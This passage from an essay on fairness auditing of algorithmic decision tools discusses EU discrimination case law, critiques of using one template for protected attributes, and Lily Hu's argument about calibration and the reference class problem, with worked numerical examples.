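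European Union law leaves more to the court. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell reviewed the case law in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) and found no fixed reference group and no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. Judges decide in each case who is disadvantaged, whom to compare them with and how large a gap matters.

In *CHEZ*, a 2015 case from Bulgaria, an electricity company had put its meters at least six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district and under two metres elsewhere. The Court of Justice treated all the company's urban customers as comparable, whichever district they lived in. *Seymour-Smith*, a 1999 case, concerned a British rule that workers needed two years in a job before they could claim unfair dismissal. Among men, 77.4% met the condition, compared with 68.9% of women, so the impact ratio was 0.89, which would pass the four-fifths rule. The Court doubted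 that this gap was enough on its face, but said that a smaller gap could count if it lasted for years. The House of Lords later accepted that the gap had been large enough and found the two-year rule justified.

This flexibility lets a court fit the comparison to the facts, but a developer can't know in advance which comparison a judge will choose. Wachter and colleagues therefore want auditors to supply evidence and leave the verdict to the court. They propose a standard statistic that compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people accepted, among applicants who are alike in relevant ways. The first share is larger exactly when the group's selection rate is lower than that of all the other comparable applicants, so those applicants are the reference group for this measure too.

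### One template for race, sex, age and disability

Technical papers often define a protected attribute $A$ that could stand for any characteristic, with $A = 1$ for the privileged group and every other value for the unprivileged group. Angelina Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, argues that researchers who do this carry over assumptions from one kind of discrimination to another without checking them. One benchmark for language models applied each stereotype about a particular group to every group, so it treated "Asians should not be in the STEM fields" as a stereotype, when the usual stereotype is closer to the reverse.

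The law treats protected attributes differently. After *Ames*, Title VII protects men and women equally, and White and Black workers equally. But younger workers have no claim when an employer favours older ones, nor do people who lose out for not having a disability have one under the Americans with Disabilities Act. A permanent reference group therefore fits age and disability better than race and sex. In Wang's example from pay, the Equal Pay Act covers only sex and requires the jobs to be substantially similar, whereas Title VII covers both race and sex without that requirement, so the right comparison pool can depend on the attribute and the statute.

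Comparisons also differ in whom they leave out. According to Wang, comparing Black and White Americans omits about 11% of the population, while comparing men and women omits 1% to 2%. An auditor might reasonably count a multiracial person in two racial groups, but counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman would contradict what "non-binary" means. Comparing disabled and non-disabled people omits nobody, but it puts people with very different needs into one focal group.

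Suppose a video interview tool selects half of all applicants without a disability. Of 100 disabled applicants, it selects 40 of the 80 who have no difficulty speaking and 2 of the 20 who have a speech impairment. The impact ratio is 0.84 for disabled applicants overall, but 0.20 for those with a speech impairment. Changing the reference group wouldn't reveal this gap, because the focal group combines applicants with and without speech impairments.

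Using one template has advantages, which Wang acknowledges. An auditor who already measures pay gaps by sex can easily add disability, which might otherwise go unmeasured. Using a separate method for every attribute would take more work, so some auditors would measure fewer attributes. Wang asks only that researchers explain why a method made for one attribute suits another. An auditor could do this with one sentence per attribute, naming the reference group and the reason for choosing it.

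### From a group's rate to one person's score

Lily Hu's (2024) criticism of calibration in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* raises a deeper question about what any group's rate can establish about one of its members. A risk score is calibrated within groups if, among people with the same score, the same share of each group goes on to have the outcome, and that share matches the score. Philosophers and lawyers often say that such a score "means the same thing" whichever group a person belongs to.

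Hu's example is Emily, a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8, which is supposed to indicate an 80% risk. The tool is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex.

| Group Emily belongs to | Share who have the outcome, among those with a score of 8 |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White 20-year-old women | 70% |

All four figures are correct, so an official can't use calibration by race to determine what Emily's 8 means. Choosing among them is the reference class problem, an old puzzle about which group's statistics to apply to a single case. Using the narrowest group doesn't settle the choice, because her job or address would define a narrower one, perhaps with a different rate. Calibrating the tool for more groups doesn't solve the problem either, because if a tool makes any mistakes, the people it is wrong about form a group for which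 it is miscalibrated. Hu adds that anyone who knew the right group for each person could look up that group's rate and wouldn't need calibration to interpret the score.

One reply is that fairness to groups is what matters. Hu discusses an example from the philosopher Benjamin Eva, in which a tool predicts accidents from drivers' credit scores. It gives old and young drivers with good credit the same score, although 2.5% of the old drivers have accidents and 3.75% of the young ones do. It also gives old and young drivers with bad credit the same score, although 5% of the old drivers have accidents and 3.75% of the young ones do. The errors cancel, so old and young drivers have equal average scores and equal average risks, and Eva considers the tool fair to both groups. Hu answers that this is no consolation to an old driver with good credit, an argument similar to the Supreme Court's reasoning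 in *Connecticut v. Teal*.

Hu thinks the problem affects every group statistic used to show that individuals are treated fairly. Group audits can still be useful. An auditor who reports that a tool selected 42 of 100 applicants in one group and 50 of 100 in another describes what happened to 200 people without drawing a conclusion about any one applicant's ability. A regulator can use the gap as a reason to examine the tool. Hu accepts that her argument may not move people who care about fairness to groups or who use calibration as a diagnostic.

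An auditor still has to choose which groups to compare, but can do so on different grounds. Eva would choose the groups that matter for social, political, economic or historical reasons. This fails as a way of estimating Emily's risk, because the history of a category doesn't make it the best predictor. But it is a sensible way to decide which disparities a regulator should look for, and it is roughly what legislators do when they list protected attributes.

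Hu's argument is stronger when someone uses a group result to justify a decision about one person. A judge who relied on Flores and colleagues' comparison of COMPAS labels by race could badly overestimate a woman's risk, because women reoffended less than their scores implied. The CFPB had the same problem when deciding which borrowers to pay after the Ally settlement. An employer also can't justify rejecting a particular applicant with a passing impact ratio alone.
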